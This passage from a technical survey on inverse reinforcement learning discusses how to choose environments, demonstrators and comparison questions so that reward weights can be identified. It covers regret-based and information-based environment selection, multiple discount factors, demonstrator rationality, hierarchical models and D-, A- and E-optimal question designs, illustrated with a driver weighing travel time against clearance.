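Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which the current knowledge of the reward is least adequate for acting well. Their method starts with a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations so far. They score each environment T by its Bayesian regret,

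min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)],

where the expectation is over rewards R drawn from the posterior. V*(R, T) is the most reward that any policy could collect in T if R were the true reward, and V^π(R, T) is what policy π would collect. The minimum picks out the policy that loses least on average. Because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, this is the best policy under the average reward. The next demonstration takes place in the environment with the highest score.

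For example, suppose two sets of weights for the driver are equally plausible: 2 for time and 0 for clearance, or 0 for time and 2 for clearance. In a town where one route is better on both features, both sets favour that route and the regret is zero. In another town, a street saves 0.5 units more time than a lane but has 0.5 units less clearance. The street is better by one unit under the first set and worse by one unit under the second. Any policy has an expected loss of 0.5, so the next trip should be in this town.

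If the regret is zero in every available environment, the average reward already gives an optimal policy in all of them. The rule therefore does not use demonstrations to reduce uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour in those environments.

The version for small problems, ED-BIRL, samples rewards from the posterior, finds the environment with the highest regret, records a demonstration there, and updates the posterior. If the researcher can change the transitions in each state independently, a modified planning algorithm finds the highest-regret environment without trying every combination. Otherwise, the researcher samples environments and simulates policies in them.

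ED-AIRL, the version for larger problems, replaces the posterior with a set of candidate rewards, one fitted to the demonstrations from each environment, and treats them as equally likely. It also fits a joint reward to all the demonstrations, and picks the environment where optimizing the joint reward gives the highest regret under the candidates. This could fail when features are nearly collinear. If the demonstrations from two environments both leave the weights on time and clearance undetermined, the fitting procedure may divide the credit between the two features in the same arbitrary way both times. The candidates would then agree, and the calculated regret would be small even though the weights were still uncertain.

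Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL in a maze with three goals, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The method could add or move obstacles, and it received two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all the goals and most or all of the lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator never had a reason to visit the others. Demonstrations in three randomly generated mazes didn't reveal all the goals either. For this test, the paper shows example mazes instead of error rates over many runs, so the results illustrate the method more than they measure its performance.

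They then tested ED-AIRL in a continuous maze and on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and ten others for testing, with different walls, gravity or body shapes. The method used 50 demonstrations, spread over ten environments in the maze and five in each robot task. The table gives the average score in the test environments, where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

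| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret did better than random choice on two tasks and worse on the other two, but all four differences were smaller than two standard errors. Both rules beat a single environment on the three robots, by wider and more consistent margins than those between the two rules. These results are better evidence for using several environments than for choosing them by regret. On Swimmer, plain imitation of the demonstrator scored 130, far above any learned reward, because the imitated behaviour happened to work under every change of gravity and body shape.

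### Choosing where most information remains

Villin and colleagues choose environments by comparing the information each could supply with the information already collected. The researcher has a fixed list of environments, and the reward is linear in known features. The demonstrator is entropy-regularised, and the researcher knows how random its choices are. In each round, the researcher picks an environment and records one or more demonstrations in it. The aim is to minimise the largest loss that a policy trained on the learned reward would have in any environment on the list.

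The method measures information by the curvature of the optimal value, which is the most reward the demonstrator can expect in an environment, including the bonus for randomness. The slope of the optimal value with respect to the weights equals the demonstrator's average features, so the curvature is the rate at which those averages change with the weights. The curvature equals the covariance matrix from the first example when transitions are deterministic, the starting state is fixed and the weights are in units of the driver's randomness.

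The method estimates the weights by minimising the sum, over all rounds, of the optimal value minus the weighted sum of the recorded features. This gives the same condition as the joint fit described earlier.

Before fitting, the method removes from each environment's data any reward direction that behaviour in that environment cannot reveal. Suppose one of the features is rain, and the recorded days happened to be wetter than average. Changing the reward for rain cannot make the modelled driver experience more of it, so the fitting procedure would keep raising that reward and never match the records. The correction prevents this by keeping rain out of the fit.

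The researcher first uses the environments in turn, because early estimates of the weights may be too poor to show which environments are informative. The proof requires this phase to continue until the information passes the threshold described earlier. How long that takes depends on the true weights, and the bound that a researcher can calculate is very loose, so Villin and colleagues use a third of the budget for this phase in their experiments.

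In the second phase, the method calculates the information matrix I_e that one more round in each environment e would add at the current estimate. It then picks the environment with the largest gain,

gain(e) = log det(I_total + I_e) − log det(I_total),

where I_total is the sum of the matrices so far, also calculated at the current estimate. The calculation covers only directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. After recording the new demonstrations, the researcher fits the weights again and recalculates every matrix.

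Suppose the researcher has recorded 90 of the driver's trips in the first town, where the correlation is 0.99. These trips give about 179 units of information about the sum of the weights and 0.9 about their difference. Another trip there has a gain of 0.02, compared with 0.75 in an uncorrelated town and 1.17 in a town with a correlation of −0.99. If only the towns with correlations of 0.99 and −0.99 were available, the method would choose the second for the next 90 trips, until the researcher had equal information about the sum and the difference.

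The determinant is much more useful for choosing the next environment than for judging whether data separate two features, where the first example showed it to be unreliable. One extra unit of information more than doubles the information about the difference but adds less than 1% to the information about the sum, so choosing environments by the determinant favours the difference, which is weakly determined.

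Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds if the researcher replaces the log-determinant with the trace of I_e·I_total⁻¹. This trace is twice the expected loss in environment e, according to the formula used earlier to decide how many trips to move. So when errors are small, choosing the environment with the most remaining information is nearly the same as choosing the one where the current estimate is likely to do worst.

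The two approaches can differ when errors are larger. Suppose the plausible weights are either 2 and 0 or 1.5 and 0.5. In the town with the street and the lane, the street is better under both sets, so the Bayesian regret is zero. An entropy-regularised driver would take the street 73% of the time with the first set and 62% with the second, so trips there would still help to distinguish the two sets. Knowing which set is right wouldn't change the best route in this town, but it could in another.

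Villin and colleagues also mention two related methods from 2024. AMBER, by Nitschke and colleagues, chooses environments that maximise the entropy of behaviour. The other, by Bajgar and colleagues, maximises expected information gain.

### The error rate and the remaining bias

Once the first phase has done its work, and provided that it takes up at most half the budget, the loss in any environment on the list is at most of order

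d*·d_U/(n·m),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, and d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments on the list can reveal between them. The effective dimension d* is larger when luck has more influence on the recorded features. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the limit.

This formula does not include the number of environments, although that number does affect the length of the first phase. The comparable limit for taking turns replaces d_U with the number of environments when only one of them is informative. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee when there are more environments than unknown directions. With two weights and ten towns, its guarantee is better by a factor of five.

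Switching environments after every demonstration may be inconvenient. Collecting up to d*·H² demonstrations per round does not change the order of the limit, where H is the length of a demonstration and the weights are again in units of the driver's randomness. For two weights and deterministic ten-step trips, this is 200 demonstrations. Even a smaller batch can be wasteful, though. In the ten-town example, a first batch of 100 trips in the wrong town would waste nearly all of them.

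For an environment outside the list, the limit also includes the second term mentioned earlier, which covers directions that no listed environment reveals. This term is proportional to the square of the largest weights the researcher considers possible, and to the information the new environment would supply about those directions. For example, an error in the weight on height gained could lead the policy to the wrong car park in a new town.

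The selection rule cannot reduce this bias, because it can only choose environments from the list. It also doesn't reveal the bias, because the gain leaves out these directions. The researcher therefore has to check for these directions separately and, if one matters where the policy will be used, add an environment to the list.

Mistakes by the demonstrator leave a similar permanent error. Villin and colleagues show that if the demonstrator behaves as though the weights differed slightly from the true ones, the limit increases in proportion to the reward the demonstrator loses. A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's randomness has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by a constant, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

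### Experiments with ten environments and 100 mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on the random environments described earlier, in sets of ten. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resembled the others much more than the rest did. Each method received 100 demonstrations, one per round. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

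| Rule | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Most information, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most information, after taking turns for a third of the budget | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Highest Bayesian regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, using several environments made a large difference, but choosing among them added little. The method chose each environment about equally often, which was close to taking turns. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, choosing from the start reduced the loss by 36% compared with taking turns. The method concentrated on the environment least like the others and on those whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the set.

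The sets differed in their second principal angles as well as in how evenly their environments varied. These angles averaged about 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets and 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse ones. Differences between the columns are therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons between rules within a column are more reliable.

The first phase, which the proof requires, did not help in practice. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the loss on the training environments rose steadily as the first phase took up more of the budget. Spending a third of the budget on it increased the loss by about 15%, and taking turns throughout roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may do well without a first phase because it already begins with environments that reveal new directions. A researcher could reasonably keep a short first phase to guard against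 poor early estimates.

They also tested a version that picks all the environments in advance, by calculating the information for a demonstrator whose weights are all zero. This would suit a researcher who must book a driver and several test sites months ahead. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best such version had a loss of 12.64 in unseen environments, about the same as choosing one at a time. But in a separate test on mazes, planning ahead did worse than taking turns. The information at zero weights can be misleading when the true reward makes the demonstrator go to a few particular places.

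Each set in that test had up to 100 mazes on a grid of 49 cells, with three goals of different value. With 100 mazes, choosing by information from the start reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. The version with a first phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active choice also did better with smaller sets of five and 20 mazes.

The experiments are evidence that the rule works, but the guarantee does not explain these improvements. The rewards have 100 unknowns in the random environments and 245 in the mazes, and most of them are probably identifiable. Both experiments therefore have more identifiable unknowns than environments, which makes the guarantee's limit for active choice no better than its limit for taking turns.

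### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

Roughly a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the method often chose one of these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable environments yield no information, and that their rule has the advantage of generally avoiding them.

The two views rest on different assumptions about what the researcher already knows. When the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, an entropy-regularised demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the cells within reach are all worth the same. In the experiment by Villin and colleagues, every combination of cell and action has its own unknown reward, and nearly all of these rewards are zero. Random wandering therefore reveals many of them at once.

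With a hand-designed reward, the researcher has usually assumed most of this from the start. If the only features are reaching a goal and touching lava, all other cells have equal reward by definition, and a demonstration in a maze with no goal or lava within reach reveals nothing about the reward. The argument also holds only if the demonstrator moves at random when no action affects the reward. A person who finds every goal blocked might stand still or stop the task, and the method would wrongly infer a preference for certain cells or actions.

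Villin and colleagues use a separate unknown for each state and action in all their experiments. Such features can also be nearly collinear, for example when everyone who enters a corridor passes through the same cells. But the experiments do not test how well the method separates the weights of correlated hand-designed features, such as travel time and clearance. The theory covers these features, and the two-weight example suggests that the method could save many trips. How many it saves in practice would depend on whether the list contains environments where the features vary separately and on how well the model describes the demonstrator.

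The selection adds little computation because it uses the best policy for the current reward in each listed environment, which the fitting procedure already produces. The regret rule, by contrast, requires new planning runs for every candidate reward in every environment, and the number of candidates grows with each round.

### What a teacher who knows the reward would choose

Sometimes the person giving the demonstrations can also choose the environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as few environments and as little feedback as possible. The results show what a good choice of environments and feedback can achieve, but a researcher who doesn't know the reward cannot follow the same procedure.

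The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory, or stop the agent before it does something bad. This feedback contains no errors. Each piece implies one or more inequalities in which the preferred trajectory has at least as much reward as an alternative. The method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), lists all the distinct inequalities that feedback in the available environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

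The paper compares the kinds of feedback in a small gridworld with two features. With one to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, although comparisons left one nearly as small by 15 to 20 pieces. One optimal demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative in each state along the way, whereas a comparison gives only one inequality. Counting pieces of feedback instead of effort probably favours demonstrations, which usually take longer to give.

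With unlimited feedback, the order reverses and comparisons become more informative than demonstrations. Optimal demonstrations never show which of two inferior routes is better. If the ring road is always best, a driver who makes no mistakes will never reveal whether the fast street through the market is preferable to the slow lane along the river, but a comparison of the two can. The paper proves that all possible comparisons together leave a smaller region than all possible demonstrations, provided that at least one ranking of two trajectories does not already follow from the demonstrations. The difference is smaller for an entropy-regularised driver, whose occasional trips on inferior routes slowly reveal how the driver ranks them.

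The main experiments used two sets of 50 environments, with ten from each held out for testing. One set was gridworlds, and the other was mazes with lava that used four hand-designed features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a small penalty per step. HSCOT had zero regret in the unseen gridworlds and almost none in the unseen mazes, while feedback chosen at random under the same budget left more regret in both. HSCOT also needed slightly fewer environments. For demonstrations in the lava mazes, it used 5.5 on average, compared with 7.1 for random choice.

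The lava features are closer to what a designer would choose, and some of them are probably correlated, since an agent has to pass next to lava before stepping onto it. But the paper does not report the strength of these correlations or the accuracy of the learned weights. The true weight on each step was only −0.05, compared with −8 for being on lava, so a large relative error in the step weight might have barely lowered the agent's performance.

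Counting inequalities is also a crude guide when features are nearly collinear. HSCOT counts an inequality that is almost parallel to an earlier one the same as one in a completely new direction. This does no harm if the teacher can cover the whole list, but if the teacher can cover only part of it, the information matrix would be a better guide to which feedback separates the weights.

The kind of feedback also matters less than whether it involves the features in question. In the lava mazes, randomly chosen emergency stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons, although each supplies only one inequality. The stops usually came just before the agent entered lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

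## Using different demonstrators

A second driver can reveal something new about the weights even on the same streets. This is simplest when both drivers have the same weights but differ in patience, skill or consistency, because all their trips then depend on the same unknown weights. A driver with different weights adds new unknowns, and that driver's trips help only if the researcher knows something about how the two sets of weights are related.

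### Different discount factors

Suppose a route always yields one unit of feature A now and one unit of feature B five steps later, and the features have reward weights w_A and w_B. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the later reward by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and values the route at w_A + 0.59·w_B. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at w_A + 0.03·w_B. Because the features are perfectly collinear, neither driver's choices alone can separate the weights, but both drivers' choices together give two equations in two unknowns.

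If the researcher can estimate each driver's value for the route with a standard error of 0.1, subtracting one from the other gives w_B with a standard error of 0.25. That error would rise to 0.96 if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.85, so the drivers need to differ a good deal in patience. The features also have to arrive at different times. If A and B both came five steps later, each driver would value the route at some multiple of w_A + w_B, and observing the second driver would provide no information about the difference between w_A and w_B.

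Rolland and colleagues give a condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two entropy-regularised demonstrators who act in the same environment, with the same reward but different known discount factors. T(a) is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The researcher stacks the differences T(a₁) − T(a), for every action a other than a₁, into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

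The condition follows from the requirement that both policies imply the same reward. If v₁ and v₂ are potentials that produce the same undetectable reward change for the two demonstrators, then for every action a

v₁ − v₂ = T(a)·(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the function in brackets must have the same expected next value for every action. If the matrix has rank |S| − 1, only constant functions have this property, so v₁ and v₂ must also be constant.

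The condition, like the rank test, fails when the state includes something the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather. It also fails, less obviously, on a chessboard whose edges wrap around, if the agent has to move one square up, down, left or right. Every move then takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so a bonus for white squares affects no decision, and no pair of discount factors can reveal it.

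The discount factors do not appear in the condition, so if one pair of different values satisfies it, every such pair does. In the 100-cell gridworld described earlier, changing only the discount factor was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that a third discount factor adds no information beyond the first two if at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action leads to the same place. Moves in a grid commute except at the edges, and in their windy gridworld two discount factors were still enough to predict behaviour under a third.

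### When the discount factors are unknown

Researchers rarely know how much weight people give to immediate results relative to later ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The doctors may have the same goal but give different weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

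In the example with two features, a wrong guess about patience leads to wrong weights. If both true weights are 1, the patient driver values the route at 1.59 and the impatient one at 1.03. A researcher who assumes discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.5 can still match both values exactly, with weights of 0.97 for A and 1.89 for B, so the fit doesn't reveal the mistake.

Yao and colleagues prove that, after assuming the wrong discount factors for entropy-regularised demonstrators, either no reward reproduces all the policies or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that reward may be wrong. They also show that simply adding the discount factors to a standard method as extra unknowns can fail. If demonstrators always act optimally, the method may give several of them the same discount factor, although no single discount factor could explain their different behaviour.

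Their method for this case searches over discount factors in an outer loop and solves for the reward in an inner one. It requires the demonstrators' policies to be clearly distinguishable under the learned reward. The computation needed for a grid search grows exponentially with the number of demonstrators, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. They report that in their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward. A third demonstrator can therefore help estimate the discount factors, even when two would be enough to determine the reward if the discount factors were known.

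### Different abilities and constraints

A driver's abilities and constraints affect which trajectories are available and how reliably each action works. Two drivers who differ in these are in effect acting in different environments, so the researcher can add their information matrices in the same way. The gridworld settings with a 0.4 and a 0.2 chance of a random move, which together passed the rank test, could also describe a clumsy person and a more skilful one on the same map.

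Constraints can be especially informative when they rule out the routes that are good on every feature. Suppose a van is too tall for every route except the two extremes from the earlier calculation, the fast street through the market and the slow lane along the river, which differ by 4 along the weakly determined direction. If the van driver finds them equally good, each trip gives 4 units of information about the difference between the weights, compared with 0.01 from the original driver.

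However, the researcher has to know about the constraint. Otherwise the van driver will seem to avoid the ring road by choice, and the fit will wrongly suggest that the driver dislikes quick routes with few pedestrians.

### How much randomness helps

So far, the size of the weights has also represented the driver's consistency. To compare drivers with the same weights but different consistency, the researcher needs a separate parameter β, which makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(β·w·φ(τ)). A driver with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large β chooses almost perfectly.

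The earlier formula for the information from a choice between two routes then becomes β²·p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ, where p is the probability of taking the better route. The table assumes that the researcher knows β, that Δ has unit length and that the better route is worth one unit more.

| β | Chance of taking the better route | Information per trip | Trips needed for a standard error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
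| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | about 22,000 |

As before, a nearly perfect driver reveals little beyond which route is better, and a very random driver's choices barely depend on the rewards. The most informative driver takes the better route about 92% of the time, and drivers more random than that are less informative.

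The best β is about 2.4 divided by the difference in reward. If the routes differ by 0.1, the best β is 24, and each trip by a driver with that β supplies 44 units. A researcher who can offer a series of close choices, as in the binary search described earlier, should therefore prefer a very consistent demonstrator. Some inconsistency helps if the driver repeats the same unequal choice every morning.

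Randomness also does more harm when there are many mediocre options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyses a person who can demonstrate one of a few informative behaviours or one of many cautious ones that reveal less. As the number of cautious options grows, a noisy person becomes more likely to pick one. Asking the person to compare two extreme options removes the cautious ones from the choice, but the comparison may be about a part of the reward that does not matter.

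In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested the wider claim that imperfect behaviour can be more informative. They simulated demonstrators in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and calculated the exact posterior over 64 possible rewards. The demonstrators had eight kinds of bias, including random choice, short-sightedness and optimism. With 30 recorded steps and a correct model of the bias, seven of the eight biases, each at its best setting, gave better estimates than perfect rationality. A β of 10 gave one of the three best results.

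Choosing the best setting after seeing the results favours the biased demonstrators, and no real people took part. But Chan and colleagues also prove that this kind of random choice can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect choice. Short-sightedness can help too. In their driving example, a rational driver merges behind another car whether or not they value speed highly, while a short-sighted driver who values speed starts to overtake, which reveals the weight on speed.

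These gains depend on having the right model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, the estimates could be worse than the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave better estimates than treating the bias as noise.

The researcher usually has to estimate β as well. If two drivers have the same weights, they can estimate the ratio of the drivers' βs, but the overall scale is arbitrary until one β is fixed.

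### Pooling people with different weights

Suppose half of a large group of drivers have weights of 4 for time and 0 for clearance, and the other half have 0 and 4. The researcher records 1,000 drivers. Each driver chooses once between routes that differ only by one unit of time saved, and once between routes that differ only by one unit of clearance.

Drivers in the first half take the quicker route 98% of the time, and those in the second half take it 50% of the time. Overall, 74% of choices favor the quicker route, and 74% favor clearance. A model with one set of weights for all drivers fits these totals perfectly, with both weights estimated at 1.05 and a standard error of 0.07 for each. These estimates are precise, but no driver's actual weights are close to them.

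The pooled estimate also differs from the group's average weights, which are 2 and 2. The probability of a choice cannot exceed one, so people with strong preferences affect the totals less than their weights would suggest. If the second half of the group had weights of 0 and 1, the average driver would value time four times as much as clearance, but the pooled estimate of that ratio would be about 2.2.

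In the original town, the nearly collinear features would have hidden the disagreement. Both kinds of driver put the same total weight on time and clearance, so both strongly prefer the ring road. Their differences show only on routes that separate time from clearance, which is also where pooling is most harmful.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everyone's data and fitting each person separately. Each person has their own weights, which come from a shared distribution, and the researcher estimates the weights and the distribution together. The estimates for people with little data then rely more on data from the rest of the group.

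For example, suppose 25 drivers each make 100 trips in the original town. From one driver's trips alone, we can estimate the difference between that driver's weights, scaled to unit length, with a standard error of 1.0. If the true differences vary across drivers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate for any one driver combines 20% of the estimate from that driver's trips with 80% of the group average. Its standard error is 0.48. Adding more drivers can lower this only to 0.45, because the group average contains no information about how one driver differs from it. Pooling all 2,500 trips would give a reported standard error of 0.20, which understates the error for any individual driver.

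This calculation needs the standard deviation of 0.5, which is very hard to estimate from nearly collinear data. Estimates from 25 drivers with identical weights would have a standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with about 1.12 in this example. Twenty-five drivers are too few to detect this difference reliably, so the result depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about the group.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) develops a model of this kind for several tasks or experts. Each reward is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, drawn from a distribution that the model also learns. Fixing the sum keeps the size of the reward separate from the demonstrator's consistency, which has its own prior.

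The hierarchical model was tested on up to 20 simulated tasks in random environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. It produced better policies than an earlier version that assumed one common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The common-reward version slowly got worse as tasks were added, although its policies could still outperform the demonstrator. This was a favourable test for the hierarchical model because the simulation drew rewards from the same kind of distribution that the model assumes. The test measured the quality of the policies, not the accuracy of the reward weights.

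Other models represent each person's reward as a shared reward plus an individual deviation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives person i reward weights θ + εᵢ and a separate consistency βᵢ, to distinguish a biased person from a careless one. The data cannot determine θ without a further assumption, such as that the deviations average zero, because adding an amount to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ changes no behaviour. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) similarly separates a shared task reward from a reward for each strategy, but it requires each demonstration to be labelled with its strategy.

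### Like-minded teachers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies how well a policy can do under the teachers' shared reward if the researcher ignores differences between teachers. Each teacher's reward weights equal the shared weights plus independent random noise, and each teacher behaves optimally under their own weights. The researcher sees one trajectory per teacher.

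They prove that any method that matches the teachers' average features earns about as much true reward as picking a teacher at random and copying that person. To come within ε of this benchmark with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 72·d·ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers, if the trajectories are long enough. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, coming within one unit takes about 53,000 teachers and trajectories of 36 steps. The total reward in this case is at most about 14 units. As with other guarantees of this kind, far fewer teachers may be enough in practice.

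Copying a random teacher is a reasonable benchmark only if the noise is small. The bound on its loss grows with the size of the noise and the number of features, and does not shrink with more teachers. The bound also assumes that the noise in each weight is independent of the noise in the others. The two kinds of driver in the pooling example violate this assumption, because a driver who values time more than average always values clearance less.

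No method can do better than this benchmark in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses three actions. The first is moderately good on two features, and each of the others is very good on one feature and slightly bad on the other. The first action is best when the true weights on the two features are equal, but the noise can lead exactly a third of the teachers to choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add a second pair of features on which a different action is the moderately good one. If only the second pair matters, the teachers still split into equal thirds, so no method can tell from their choices which action is best.

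Disagreement between teachers can be useful when the problem is identifiable. If each teacher makes a single choice, differences between teachers act much like randomness in one driver's choices, because the proportion who choose an option indicates how good it is. For problems with a single state and normally distributed noise, Noothigattu and colleagues look for the true weights that would produce the observed proportions.

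In a test with 500 simulated teachers, two features and three actions, the method found the best action in practically every run, except when the noise was very large or almost no teacher preferred that action. It succeeded in many cases where fewer than a third of the teachers chose the best action and where taking the most popular choice failed. But the researcher has to know the distribution of the noise, which is rarely known for real groups.

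### Rewards that hold across groups

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* keeps each group's demonstrations separate and looks for features whose weights fit every group equally well, without specifying how people differ. For each group, the method adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the group's average features and the model's. A neural network learns the features, so it can reduce the penalty by dropping whatever distinguishes one group from another.

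In a gridworld test, three groups took different paths from one corner to the opposite one. The groups differed greatly in size (the paper gives 400, 25 and 3 trajectories in one place and 40, 10 and 1 in another). Without the penalty, the learned reward mostly traced the recorded paths. With it, the reward increased more smoothly towards the goal and reflected the different paths.

The paper also tested five simulated robots whose body mass changed after the reward had been learned. With one standard learning method, a two-legged walker scored −3 without a penalty, 3,388 with an ordinary smoothness penalty and 4,163 with the invariance penalty. For a one-legged hopper, the scores were 78, 3,383 and 3,335. Across three learning methods and five robots, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 cases, but the ordinary penalty was enough to produce much of the improvement for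 these two robots. The demonstrations varied because of random noise in the robots' actions, so the test provides little evidence about people with different priorities.

A learned reward can be invariant across demonstrators even if none of them holds it. In the pooling example, the two kinds of driver differ in average time savings and average clearance, but these averages add up to the same total for each kind. A single learned feature equal to that sum, with a weight of 1.05, is the reward that pooling produced, and it would match both groups exactly and incur no penalty.

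## Planning a set of comparisons in advance

The two kinds of driver in the pooling example look alike until they have to choose between time and clearance. A researcher can make them choose by using a comparison, in which a person sees two routes and picks the better one. Neither route has to appear in the records, so the researcher can choose pairs in which the faster route has less clearance. In many projects, researchers write all the questions before anyone answers, because it is easier to send them out in one batch.

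### The information in one answer

The usual model of an answer is the Bradley–Terry model. If x is the list of the first route's features minus the second route's, the probability that the person prefers the first route is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)).

An entropy-regularised driver with only these two routes to choose from would follow the same formula, so one answer carries the same information as one of that driver's trips:

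I(w) = p(1 − p)·xxᵀ,

whatever the answer turns out to be. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that this is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. A good question therefore combines a large difference between the routes with an answer that is hard to predict.

Suppose the true weights are 1 for time and 1 for clearance. In the question x = (1, −1), the first route saves one more unit of time but has one unit less clearance. The driver is indifferent, and the answer supplies 0.5 units of information about the difference between the weights (scaled to unit length, as before). In the question x = (1, 0.9), the first route is better on both features. The driver picks it 87% of the time, and the answer supplies 0.00057 units. The first question is about 880 times as informative, with a factor of 400 coming from the features and 2.2 from the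 less predictable answer. With 100 answers, the standard error of the difference would be 0.14 for the first question and 4.2 for the second.

The researcher learns about only one combination of weights from each question, because xxᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue. Determining d weights from comparisons alone therefore takes at least d questions with linearly independent feature differences.

To compute p, the planner has to guess the weights that the questions are supposed to reveal. A wrong guess can lead it to choose a question that reveals little. At weights of 1 and 1, the question x = (3, −3) gives 4.5 units of information about the difference between the weights, nine times as much as x = (1, −1). If the weights are really 2 and 0, the driver almost always picks the quicker route, and x = (3, −3) gives only 0.04 units, compared with 0.21 for x = (1, −1). If every split from 2 and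 0 to 0 and 2 is plausible, the question with the best worst case is about x = (1.2, −1.2), which gives at least 0.22 units.

One check that doesn't require guessing the weights is whether the sum of xxᵀ over the questions has a zero eigenvalue. It has one exactly when the full information matrix does, because p(1 − p) is positive for any finite weights. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses the smallest eigenvalue of this unweighted matrix as a condition for a usable questionnaire.

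### How to divide the questions

Each of the three summaries of the information matrix gives a rule for choosing questions. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, an A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse, and an E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue.

The rules differ most when the available pairs barely separate the features. Suppose the researcher can ask 1,000 questions, the weights are both 1, and there are only two kinds of pair. Each question about a pair with x = (1, 1) gives 0.21 units of information about the sum of the weights, while each question about a pair with x = (0.1, −0.1) gives 0.005 units about their difference.

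| Design | Questions about the sum | Questions about the difference | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 500 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| A-optimal | 134 | 866 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| E-optimal | 23 | 977 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The D-optimal design splits the questions evenly between the sum and the difference, because doubling the information about either one doubles the determinant, however little each question supplies. The E-optimal design allocates enough questions to the difference to determine it as well as the sum. The A-optimal design falls between these two.

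Finding a pair that separates the features matters more than choosing the right criterion. If the second kind of pair were x = (1, −1), the choice of criterion would hardly matter. Each of the three designs would include between 296 and 500 questions about the difference and estimate it with a standard error below 0.09.

The designs also become more alike when the researcher counts existing demonstrations. The driver's 100 trips in the original town supplied 199 units of information about the sum and one about the difference. When those trips are counted, the D-optimal design assigns about 870 of the 1,000 weak questions to the difference, and the other two designs assign all of them to it. Adding the information from trips and answers together assumes that the driver is equally consistent when driving and when answering questions. If not, the researcher needs a separate consistency parameter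 for the answers.

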